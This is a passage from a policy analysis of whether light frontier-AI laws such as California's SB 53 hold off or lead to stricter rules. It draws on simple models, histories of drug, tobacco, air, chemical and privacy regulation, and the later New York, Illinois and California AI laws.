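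A simplified version shows the logic. Suppose a strict law is worth S to its supporters, what companies already do is worth V, and a campaign costs C and succeeds with probability p. The campaign is worth running only if

p × (S − V) > C.

As an invented example, suppose a strict law is worth S = 100 to its supporters, a campaign for it has a probability p = 1/2 of succeeding, and the campaign costs C = 30. If companies do nothing, the campaign's expected gain is 50, which exceeds its cost. If companies do something worth 40 to the supporters, the expected gain falls to 30, which no longer exceeds the cost, so there is no campaign and no strict law.

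Supporters of the stricter law are not necessarily worse off. In this example they receive 40 without spending anything, whereas they would have averaged 20 after costs by campaigning against companies that did nothing. The companies keep these opponents out of politics by giving them in advance part of what they would have fought for, whereas companies usually keep a rival out of a market by making entry less profitable.

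Maxwell and colleagues found that a greater threat of regulation, which they measured by membership in conservation groups, led companies to release fewer toxic chemicals. This supports the theory's claim that companies respond to a threat, but it does not show that their restraint prevented a law.

A light law can take the place of the voluntary effort in this calculation. It may even work better, because a company can abandon a promise once the campaign has broken up, while repealing a law takes a vote. There are several ways for the strategy to fail, though:

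- An accident raises the value of a strict law. If S rises from 100 to 160, the companies' effort has to be worth 100, not 40, to prevent a campaign.
- Campaigning becomes cheaper. If C falls from 30 to 10, the effort has to be worth 80. AI safety groups already have staff, donors and draft bills, so their next campaign should cost less than their first.
- Some companies leave the effort to others. Each would like the industry to look responsible at its competitors' expense. A law largely solves this problem for the companies it covers.
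- Supporters want something that a mild measure cannot supply. Someone who wants the government to be able to stop a release may put almost no value on a published safety plan.

In the model, the effects described by the ceiling claim and the first-step claim can also work against each other within one law. Suppose a light law is worth 40 to the supporters of strict rules, but its definitions and required reports reduce the cost of their next campaign from 30 to 20. The expected gain from that campaign is still 30, which is more than the new cost, so the campaign goes ahead. Whether SB 53 holds off stricter rules depends partly on whether it does more to satisfy the supporters of strict rules than to help them campaign.

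*Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a later model that includes the passage of time. In that model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. If light AI laws work the same way, they may postpone strict rules for some years without preventing them.

### What a strict bill has to beat

A light law can also make it easier for moderates to vote against a stricter bill, because the light law stays in place if the bill fails. In California, rejecting a frontier AI bill now leaves SB 53 in force, whereas before SB 53 it left the state with no frontier AI law.

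The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal analyzed this kind of choice in 1978. Suppose the legislator with the deciding vote most prefers a law at 4 on the earlier scale from 0 to 10. With no law in force, she votes for a bill at 7, because 7 is three steps from her ideal and 0 is four. If a light law at 2 already exists, she votes against the same bill, because the existing law is only two steps from her ideal. The light law lowers the strictest bill she would accept from just under 8 to just under 6.

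The light law lowers the strictest level she would accept, though she would still vote to tighten the rules to 5. Advocates who want a law at 7 therefore have a reason to block the light law and hold out for a stricter one.

Holding out for a strict bill helps advocates only if the person with the deciding vote prefers that bill to no law. In 2024 that person was Newsom, and he preferred no law to SB 1047. SB 53 therefore did not prevent a stricter law that he would otherwise have signed. But his term ends in January 2027. The next governor will compare any strict bill with SB 53, and a governor who might have signed a bill like SB 1047 if California had no law may see less need for it.

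### Copied texts

A light law can also limit what other states do if they copy it, and an AI law from California is an obvious one to copy. Legislators with few staff find it hard to draft a technical bill, and copying a text that has already survived lobbying and a governor's review saves them most of the work. Political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that state legislators with fewer resources relied more on model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of conservative legislators and businesses.

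Companies have a reason to encourage states to copy a light law, because a second state with the same text adds little to their costs, while a state with different rules adds real work. Each copy also strengthens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because a stricter state then departs from a standard that several others have accepted.

In September 2025, New York Governor Hochul was considering a bill with fines of up to $30 million, while California, where most of the companies are based, was settling on a maximum of $1 million. Lobbyists could tell her that the lighter text was enough. Singer and Phillips-Robins instead expected California's law to put pressure on New York to at least match it. Both effects are possible, because a law that other states copy raises the standard in states that would have passed nothing and lowers it in states that would have gone further. Counting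 copied laws therefore can't show which effect is larger.

### Companies that defend the rule they already meet

A company that has hired staff and built procedures around one law has a reason to resist a different one. It can also use its compliance with the first law as a defense in lawsuits. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof, and cigarette makers cited the government's warning labels in their defense when smokers sued them.

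SB 53 probably gives companies little reason to defend it against changes, because most of those it covers already published the kind of documents it requires and so spent little to comply. Laws that require expensive testing or audits would give companies a stronger reason to defend them, but would also create more people who want the laws expanded.

The defense may be more useful in politics than in court. Before SB 53 passed, industry groups had to argue that California needed no such law. Now they can argue that the state has one and should wait to see how it works. That argument is more reasonable and harder for moderates to dismiss. Supporters of SB 53 made it easier to argue this by presenting the law as a way to gather evidence before regulating further.

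### Amending a weak law

Advocates who accept light laws often reply that even a weak law gives the legislature something to amend. Woodside, for example, argues that transparency rules are "evidence-generating policy" that helps legislators target later rules.

Taken literally, the reply proves little, because a California legislature with no AI law could pass a strict one with the same majorities and signature it would need to amend SB 53. The reply is convincing only if amending is easier in practice because the definitions already exist and the reports have shown what is missing. But that assumes the first-step claim, so the reply cannot be used to prove it.

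A better argument for accepting a weak law is that it does some good in the meantime. Advocates had tried a strict bill in 2024 and ended the year with nothing. Refusing SB 53 would have left California without incident reports or whistleblower protection while advocates waited for a different governor or a disaster. Someone who thinks catastrophe could come within a few years should give a lot of weight both to this benefit and to the risk that a light law delays a strict one until it is too late to help.

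The reply fails for the states if Congress bars them from setting rules stricter than a light standard. Advocates would then have to get the amendment through Congress, however persuasive California's incident reports were.

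## What first laws led to in other industries

Other industries had light first laws long before AI did, so we can see what came after them. Stricter laws followed for medicines, for air pollution, and for personal data in California. The rules on cigarettes and chemicals stayed weak for about four decades. The lighter state privacy laws modeled on Virginia's have mostly stayed light too, but they date only from 2021.

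These six cases were chosen to include both outcomes, so the even split does not indicate how often light laws grow stricter. The cases can disprove claims that light laws always lead to strict ones or that they never do. They can also show how laws grew stricter in the cases where they did, and how long it took.

### Medicines

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was mainly a labeling law. It banned adulterated and mislabeled food and medicines and required makers to declare certain ingredients, including alcohol, opium and cocaine. It did not require anyone to test a medicine or get permission to sell it. States kept their own drug laws, except where they conflicted with the federal one.

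In 1911 the Supreme Court narrowed the act, deciding that it covered lies about what a medicine contained but not about what it could cure. Congress banned false claims of cures the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud, so someone who believed in a useless product could keep selling it. *Part II* of the Food and Drug Administration's official history gives the example of Banbar, a worthless diabetes treatment that the old law protected.

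After Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, the FDA campaigned to replace the 1906 act. It exhibited bad products that were legal under the act, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a tonic that contained radium. A reporter called the exhibition "The American Chamber of Horrors". The replacement bill still stalled in Congress for five years.

In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that patients with streptococcal infections had safely taken as a tablet or powder. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. A few animal tests or a look through the medical journals would have revealed the danger, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine,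 1981). Patients drank less than six of the 240 gallons Massengill made. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children.

Selling an untested, poisonous drug was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. If the label had read "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover the drug. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained publicly that he had to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding", and he used the deaths to press for the stalled bill.

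Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. Makers now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA normally had 60 days to object, and if it didn't, sales could begin. The medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how this changed the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated bad products into one that increasingly evaluated new ones.

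This supports the delay claim less than it first appears to. Ballentine reports that Congress added the section on new drugs in response to the deaths, so opponents who had held up a moderate bill for years ended up with a stricter one. But if Congress had passed the moderate bill in 1935, Massengill could still have sold its elixir without testing it, and Congress would then have had the same reason to require safety tests. The 1906 act didn't soften the response to the disaster either, and its weakness became Campbell's main argument for a stricter law.

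The next big change came 24 years later. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices since 1959, and by mid-1962 his bill was in trouble. Then the American public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The 1938 act had allowed Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, to keep the drug off the American market by repeatedly finding the safety evidence inadequate.

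Although the 1938 act had largely worked, Congress tightened it that October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA to approve it rather than for a deadline to pass. The thalidomide scandal helped pass the efficacy rule, even though the drug's problem was safety. The final law left out Kefauver's main proposals on prices.

Drug law supports the first-step claim, mostly because the 1906 act needed federal officials to enforce it. Those officials learned where the act failed, collected examples and were already campaigning for a new law when the disaster came. But Ballentine's article and *Part II* are both FDA publications, and the agency benefits from a history in which disasters prove it needed more power. The process was also slow, and in 1936 the 1906 act would still have looked like a law that stayed weak.

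### Cigarettes

In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Within six months the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced that cigarette packs and advertisements would have to warn that smoking could kill. Some states were considering their own warning labels.

In 1965 Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which required one sentence on each pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." No state or federal agency could require any other health statement on packs, and the FTC could not require warnings in advertisements until July 1969. By accepting a mild label, the cigarette companies avoided the stricter ones that the FTC and the states were considering.

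The FTC's authority over advertisements was due to return in 1969, which forced Congress to reopen the subject. As the date approached, the FTC revived its plan, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, proposed to take cigarette commercials off the air. Rather than let the agencies act, Congress passed a new law, which President Nixon signed in April 1970. It strengthened the warning on packs and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971.

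The cigarette companies had a reason to give way on the broadcasting ban. Since 1967 the FCC had required stations that ran cigarette commercials to air antismoking messages for free, and most of those messages would disappear along with the commercials. The companies also got broader preemption of state law. States could no longer impose any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes, and this time the clause had no end date.

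For decades afterwards, no federal agency had the power to regulate the cigarette itself. Congress left tobacco out of its main laws on drugs of abuse (1970), consumer products (1972) and chemicals (1976). In 1984 it replaced the single warning on packs with four rotating ones.

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court extended the cigarette companies' protection by making the labeling law a partial defense against smokers' lawsuits. The law displaced state "requirements," and the Court read that word to cover lawsuits for damages as well as state statutes, according to a report for ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure. Smokers could still sue for fraud, but they could no longer argue that advertising published after the broader clause took effect should have carried stronger warnings.

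In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, arguing that they deliver nicotine, a drug. The companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the claim five to four. The majority noted that Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, all written on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale, and had repeatedly declined to give the FDA power over them. This case supports the ceiling claim more directly than any of the others, because the Court cited the earlier light laws as a reason to strike down a stricter rule. But an agency had made that rule, and Congress could have passed a stricter statute at any time.

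In 2009, 44 years after its first cigarette law, Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which let the FDA set standards for what cigarettes contain and required companies to get its permission for new products. No single disaster preceded the act. State governments had sued the industry over the cost of treating smokers, and in 1998 the companies settled with 46 states for more than $200 billion over 25 years. The lawsuits also brought out internal documents about what the companies had known. By 2009 the largest company, Philip Morris, supported FDA regulation, while rivals complained that limits on advertising and new products would lock in its lead.

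Federal preemption covered only labels and advertising, so states and cities could still tax cigarettes and ban smoking indoors, and they did both. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 21% in 2009. Whether cigarette law stayed weak depends on what one measures. Congress banned broadcast advertising within five years of the first act but didn't regulate the product itself until 44 years after that act.

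### Carmakers and air pollution

The two-page Air Pollution Control Act of 1955 supported research and offered help to states that wanted it, but didn't require anyone to act on pollution, according to Daniels, Follett and Davis in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*. After several modest laws in the 1960s, the Clean Air Act of 1970 required national air quality standards and ordered carmakers to cut their main emissions by 90% within about six years. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Clean Coal/ Dirty Air/ Trading Filth (A)* (2011) describes it as the first law to give the federal government a major role in controlling air pollution. Environmental disasters had raised public concern, but no single one prompted the law as the elixir had prompted the 1938 drug law. In White House polls of the time, only the Vietnam War and the economy worried Americans more than the environment, while AI ranks far lower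 with voters today.

In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that significant federal air pollution laws could pass in the 1960s, before there was a strong national environmental lobby, because some of the polluting industries had come to want federal law. As DeShazo summarizes the argument in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, carmakers and soft coal producers faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws, so they sought uniform federal standards that would override them.

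To use invented numbers, suppose a carmaker would pay 100 to meet a federal standard and 40 to meet each different state standard, because each needs its own version of the car. With one or two strict states, it pays 40 or 80, so it opposes a federal law. When a third state acts, the state rules cost it 120, and a federal standard becomes cheaper. The company then supports a federal law, though it would still prefer no rules at all. It will change sides sooner if it expects the states to keep tightening their rules.

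This bargain depends on preemption, because a federal law that only set a minimum would leave the company facing state rules as well. That is why carmakers fought over California in 1967, when Congress was about to bar states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. A California senator proposed a waiver that would let his state set its own. According to Stanford University's history of the dispute, carmakers feared having to design vehicles to two standards, and their ally in the House, John Dingell, proposed an amendment to override California's rules. A committee removed the waiver, but California's representatives from both parties fought back, and the full House restored it.

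The 1970 act renewed the waiver, and about a dozen other states later adopted California's standards. Together they made up about a third of the American car market, so California's rules became in effect the national standard, according to another Stanford article. The exemption for one state had undone much of what the carmakers hoped to gain. That exemption has since proved vulnerable. In June 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked the waivers for several of California's newer vehicle rules.

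Elliott and his coauthors explained 1970 differently, because Congress went well beyond what the industry wanted. They called their explanation the "politicians' dilemma". President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, who hoped to run against him in 1972, both wanted credit for clean air. If either had settled for a moderate bill, the other could have won attention with a stricter one. Elliott and his coauthors concluded that this competition produced a stricter law than either man would have preferred. The history by Daniels and colleagues is consistent with part of this account, since it traces some of the act's boldest features, including national standards, to Nixon's administration.

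The carmakers' preemptive law stayed mild for only three years. Moving the decision to the federal government protected the companies from most state legislatures but exposed them to a contest between presidential candidates.

Legal scholars still dispute why air pollution law became federal. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues that states with serious pollution were already regulating it effectively. In his account, industry and workers in those states supported federal minimum standards because these would also burden cleaner, less developed states competing for factories. Andreen (2012), in *Of Fables and Federalism*, finds instead that state and local efforts before 1970 were patchy and mostly ineffective, and that sulfur dioxide pollution was getting much worse. In both accounts, the 1955 act did little to bring about the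 1970 act.

Andreen also describes how federal minimum standards can become the maximum without federal preemption. The Clean Air Act lets states set stricter standards for factories and power plants, but state law or policy wholly or partly bars at least 27 state agencies from exceeding the federal air standards. He takes this as a sign that states fear losing business to one another. Light federal minimum standards for AI could have the same effect in states that want to attract developers or data centers.

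The theory also led to a forecast that failed. In 2007 DeShazo applied it to climate change. Many states had passed climate laws, industry was asking for a uniform federal rule, and environmentalists wanted more than the states could deliver. DeShazo expected federal legislation with a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of emission permits. A bill passed the House in 2009 but died in the Senate. According to Johnston, it failed because most states would have lost money from such a law in the short and medium term. Conflicting state laws can therefore lead companies to ask for a federal law without Congress passing one.

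### Chemicals and personal data

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review them. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, and the EPA did not complete another like it under the old act. States could generally regulate a chemical until the EPA did. In the 2000s more states did so, and chemical companies started asking for a stronger federal law that would override state rules, much as the carmakers had. In 2016 Congress passed a reform that dropped the least-burdensome requirement, made the EPA review existing chemicals, and overrode more state law than the old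 act had.

Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a strict privacy measure on California's ballot in 2018, and the legislature passed a milder act within about a week so that he would withdraw it. The act let people see and delete the data that companies held about them and refuse its sale. It overrode city and county rules, as SB 53 does for catastrophic risk. When companies lobbied to weaken the act, Mactaggart proposed a second measure, which 56% of voters approved in November 2020. The new law created a privacy agency and new rights, and it allowed the legislature to amend it only in ways that further its purpose. It built on the 2018 act, but both laws came about because Mactaggart could take his proposals directly to voters.

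Virginia passed a lighter privacy law in 2021, with support from large technology companies. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 30 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. More than a dozen states have since adopted laws with much the same structure. These laws are too recent to count as laws that stayed weak for decades, and Connecticut has already tightened its version. It passed the law in 2022, added protections for health data and minors in 2023, and extended the law to smaller companies in 2025. States can therefore tighten a law they copied, even if most have not changed theirs much.

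### The six cases compared

| | What the first law required | Did it override other law? | Next major tightening | What prompted it | Agency already in place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, 1906 | Honest labels | Only state laws that conflicted with it | 1938 (32 years), then 1962 | Poisoned elixir; thalidomide | Yes, the FDA and its predecessor |
| Air pollution, 1955 | Nothing of polluters; it supported research | No; a 1967 law overrode state car standards except California's | 1970 (15 years) | Public concern and rivalry between Nixon and Muskie | A small federal program |
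| California privacy, 2018 | Access to data, deletion, and a right to refuse its sale | City and county rules only | 2020 (2 years) | A ballot campaign | No specialized agency |
| Cigarettes, 1965 | One warning on each pack | Yes, on labels, and from 1970 on advertising | 1970 for advertising (5 years); 2009 for the product (44 years) | An expiring clause; later lawsuits and Philip Morris's support | Yes, the FTC, but with limited powers |
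| Chemicals, 1976 | Notice of new chemicals; limits on old ones only after a difficult showing | Mostly only where the EPA acted | 2016 (40 years) | State laws and industry's wish for one rule | Yes, the EPA |
| Virginia-style privacy, from 2021 | Access to data, deletion, and a right to refuse some uses | City and county rules in many states | Partial changes in some states | Varies | No specialized agency |

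The cases classed as tightening did not always tighten much sooner than those classed as staying weak. Medicines are in the first group and chemicals in the second, but their stricter laws took 32 and 40 years to arrive. A legislator who wants to know what a bill will lead to within ten years has only two clear examples of tightening, California's privacy law and the advertising rules for cigarettes.

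European data protection went from nonbinding international principles in 1980 to a directive in 1995 and a much stronger regulation enforceable from 2018 (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021, *Accountability in AI*). Rules can also loosen, as when the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and telecommunications after growing criticism in the 1970s (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*). A comparison of only laws that tightened or stayed weak would miss such cases.

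### Disasters, agencies and preemption

Visible disasters explain the timing of drug laws very well but the timing of the other laws badly. California's privacy law fits worst, because it grew stricter in two years without a disaster in between. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke before the first act, so it cannot explain why the second was stricter. A huge number of deaths does not guarantee a strong response either. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year by the 1990s, but one at a time and decades after their first cigarette, and it moved Congress less than a single drug that killed 105 people within weeks.

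An agency can prepare a proposal and publicize the gaps in a law, though it cannot make Congress act. Having an agency in place helped in 1938, but chemicals are a serious counterexample. The EPA administered the 1976 act from the beginning, had far more staff than the FDA of the 1930s, and knew the act's defects after losing the asbestos case, yet Congress took another 25 years to fix them. With cigarettes, Congress passed the light law partly to stop an ambitious agency, the FTC, from doing more.

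Preemption separates the two groups somewhat better. The 1906 drug act and the 1955 air pollution act left state law mostly alone, while the 1965 cigarette act overrode state labels at once. A plausible reason comes from Elliott, Ackerman and Millian's theory that companies ask for a federal law when state laws become a nuisance. If Congress has already barred the states from acting, companies have less reason to ask. Chemicals are again the worst fit, because states had considerable freedom to act and the federal law still stayed weak for 40 years. Even so, state laws helped bring about the 2016 reform once enough states had acted.

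The evidence that preemption delays stricter laws comes largely from cigarettes, where the delay may have been due more to the tobacco industry's political power than to preemption itself. An industry that can persuade Congress to override the states can probably also persuade it not to pass a stricter law. Carmakers also won preemption, but within three years Congress had ordered them to cut their cars' emissions by 90%.

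## What followed the first state AI laws

State AI law has both tightened and loosened in under three years, while drug and chemical laws took decades to tighten. Colorado passed a demanding law on uses of AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. After Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York cut a stricter bill down to something close to SB 53, Illinois added yearly audits to the same approach, and California wrote rules for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

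### From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which 165 companies and organizations had opposed, and then commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its members included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Even so, Transformer found that the group's recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had rejected, though the group barely discussed legal liability. One of the main recommendations, made in June 2025, was outside auditing of developers' safety plans.

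Senator Wiener wrote that recommendation into SB 53. His July draft would have given auditors access to whatever they reasonably needed and sent their findings to the Attorney General. On 29 August the Assembly's appropriations committee, which deliberates in secret, passed the bill without the audits. The final version also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener's office told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates and academics, but would not say who had asked for which edit.

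At least one late change made the bill stricter. An amendment on 5 September lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had asked Wiener at a hearing where he got the figure of 100.

The final bill passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. With those margins, Wiener could probably have gotten a stricter bill through the legislature, and the harder problem was getting Newsom's signature.

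SB 1047 never became law, so this sequence cannot show what a first law leads to. It does bear on the delay claim, because the companies that defeated SB 1047 faced a much lighter law a year later. But this was not a proper test of the claim, since no disaster had happened in the meantime.

### Did SB 53 pull New York's law down?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The bill drew on SB 1047 and kept its ban on unsafe releases.

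A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it. Governor Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The sponsors refused. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after the two sides compromised, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

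| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Unsafe models | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
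| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney General and emergency officials | Attorney General and emergency officials | Attorney General and a new office that can make rules |

The change in coverage matters because some developers spend heavily on computing power with investors' money but have little revenue. Route Fifty notes that Chinese companies also tend to have lower revenue. The original bill could have covered both groups.

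The sponsors won back more than the reporting deadline. Companies must report an incident when they reasonably believe it has occurred, even if they are not certain. Their safety plans must describe in detail how they "handle" risks, while plans under SB 53 must describe how they "approach" them. The new office may matter most in the long run because it has rulemaking authority, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so officials could add detail to the law without a new vote.

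Assembly member Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, said the deal proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", contrary to what some in the industry had been claiming. He had an interest in presenting a compromise as a victory, but his remark is rare evidence that companies used a light law to argue against a stricter one, even though most of them had fought the light law too.

SB 53 clearly shaped the text of New York's law. Whether it also weakened the law depends on what Hochul would have done without it. She reportedly wanted a flat maximum of $1 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), and she might have asked for similar cuts in different words. She might also have vetoed the bill, as Newsom did when he faced a strict bill and had no lighter law to copy.

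Suppose, using invented numbers, that the amended law is at 2.5 on the earlier scale from 0 to 10, and that without SB 53 Hochul would either have vetoed the bill, which counts as 0, or signed a version at 4. If the chance of a veto was 20%, New York's average score without SB 53 would have been 3.2, so SB 53 lowered it. If the chance was 50%, the average would have been 2.0, so SB 53 raised it. At 37.5%, the average would have been 2.5, the same as with SB 53.

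New York is the best example so far of a light law holding back a stricter one. The governor used the text of California's SB 53 to remove a ban from the bill and cut its fines by 90%. But the legislature had to satisfy her to keep the bill alive, and the resulting law was still somewhat stricter than California's.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois went further with less opposition. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, had voted against it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the act's audit requirement a significant step beyond the California and New York laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

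Most of SB 315 follows SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Its fines of $1 million and then $3 million and its 72-hour reporting deadline match New York's. To these it adds a yearly audit of each large developer by an independent third party. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to have a safety framework begin only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). (Press coverage at the signing said that New York already required a single audit when a developer first became large enough. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds nothing comparable in either state's law.)

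The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any serious departures, and assess its internal controls. State officials can read the full report, and the company has to publish a summary. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something dangerous. He called the law "a huge step forward" but wants outside evaluators to judge safety too.

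SB 315 is good evidence for the first-step claim, although the first step and the next one happened in different states. Illinois legislators could start from a text that two governors had accepted and argue about a single addition. Similarly, in Volokh's camera example, the earlier decision had already paid most of the cost of the later one.

The earlier laws also seem to have changed what companies opposed. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 but supported the stricter SB 315. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the company still preferred federal rules but saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks". A developer already preparing to comply with two similar laws loses little when a third state copies them, even if that state adds an audit, and has much more to fear from a state that writes different rules.

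There were other causes too. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an attack on a municipal water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model. He did not attribute any of these to reports filed under SB 53, and the public could learn about the shooting and the attack without that law. The audit proposal was not new, and Wisor's organization had also co-sponsored SB 53. A persistent group of advocates might have brought the proposal to Illinois whatever California had done, but they would have had more to explain, and OpenAI would have been more hostile.

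TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private auditors would make subjective judgments without national standards or certification to guide them. The objection was reasonable, and California was already considering bills that would partly address it.

### California sets rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 directs California's Government Operations Agency to decide, by January 2028, who qualifies as an "independent verification organization", an outside body that assesses the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on the registry from selling the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*.

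Neither bill makes a developer do anything new. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no company has to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit. Verification organizations may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case.

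SB 813 changed greatly between its first draft and the final law, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the first draft, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and judges would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later draft dropped that protection and created a state commission to write safety standards. The final law includes neither the protection nor the commission. Opposition fell as the bill was cut back. The Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 in January and the last one by 37 to 0.

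The two bills are weaker evidence for the first-step claim than their timing suggests. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026), legislators introduced SB 813 in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law. AB 1405 also predates that law, since a committee held it back on 29 August 2025, the same day SB 53 lost its audits. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents SB 813 as carrying out a recommendation of Newsom's expert panel, and mentions that week's news about AI agents and inaction in Washington, but not SB 53.

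Virginia's law makes the link to SB 53 look even weaker. According to *HB 797* (2026), an entry in the bill tracker Legilist, Virginia enacted its own framework for verification organizations in April 2026, five months before California, even though it had no frontier AI law. Ohio legislators were also considering such a framework.

The bills matter mainly for the audit requirements they make possible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis, lists repeated attempts to require AI audits in California through bills on frontier models, health care, automated decisions and chatbots. None had become law. The committee suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for who may audit and by what standards, and it quoted a letter from business groups that called the existing auditing industry "virtually non-existent".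 SB 813 and AB 1405 begin to supply that framework. An earlier California Senate analysis of AB 1405 said the purpose was to have auditors ready in case the law later required audits.

They also create a group that would gain from stricter rules. SB 53 created no work for auditors, but registered auditors with a protected market would benefit a great deal from a law that forced developers to buy audits. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813. Its other supporters included AI safety groups, the Omidyar Network and the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog. Omidyar called the pair of bills "the next logical step" for California.

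TechNet opposed SB 813, arguing that a state standard would add to the patchwork of state rules. In Illinois it had objected that no standards existed, so a state could hardly satisfy it by acting alone or by waiting. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven-member commission in the July draft could know enough about every industry that uses AI. In the letters the committee quoted, neither group argued that SB 53 had already dealt with the problem. If SB 53 were holding off stricter rules in California, opponents would probably have made that argument.

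California's record is still consistent with the ceiling claim. Illinois required audits in its first frontier AI law, while California's audits were still voluntary a year after it adopted a light law. Two states are far too few to settle the question, and they differ in other ways, since most of the large developers are based in California and its governor had already resisted stricter rules twice. Illinois's law also reduces the need for a similar law in California, because developers audited in Illinois usually sell the same model everywhere.

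California widened an earlier light law. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, the legislature passed SB 1000 in 2026, which extends the state's AI Transparency Act to more companies. The act requires generative AI systems to mark the images, video and audio they produce.

### Colorado's demanding law

Colorado went the other way. Its 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that helped decide who got a job, a loan or an apartment. Developers and business users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The act also required risk-management programs and impact assessments.

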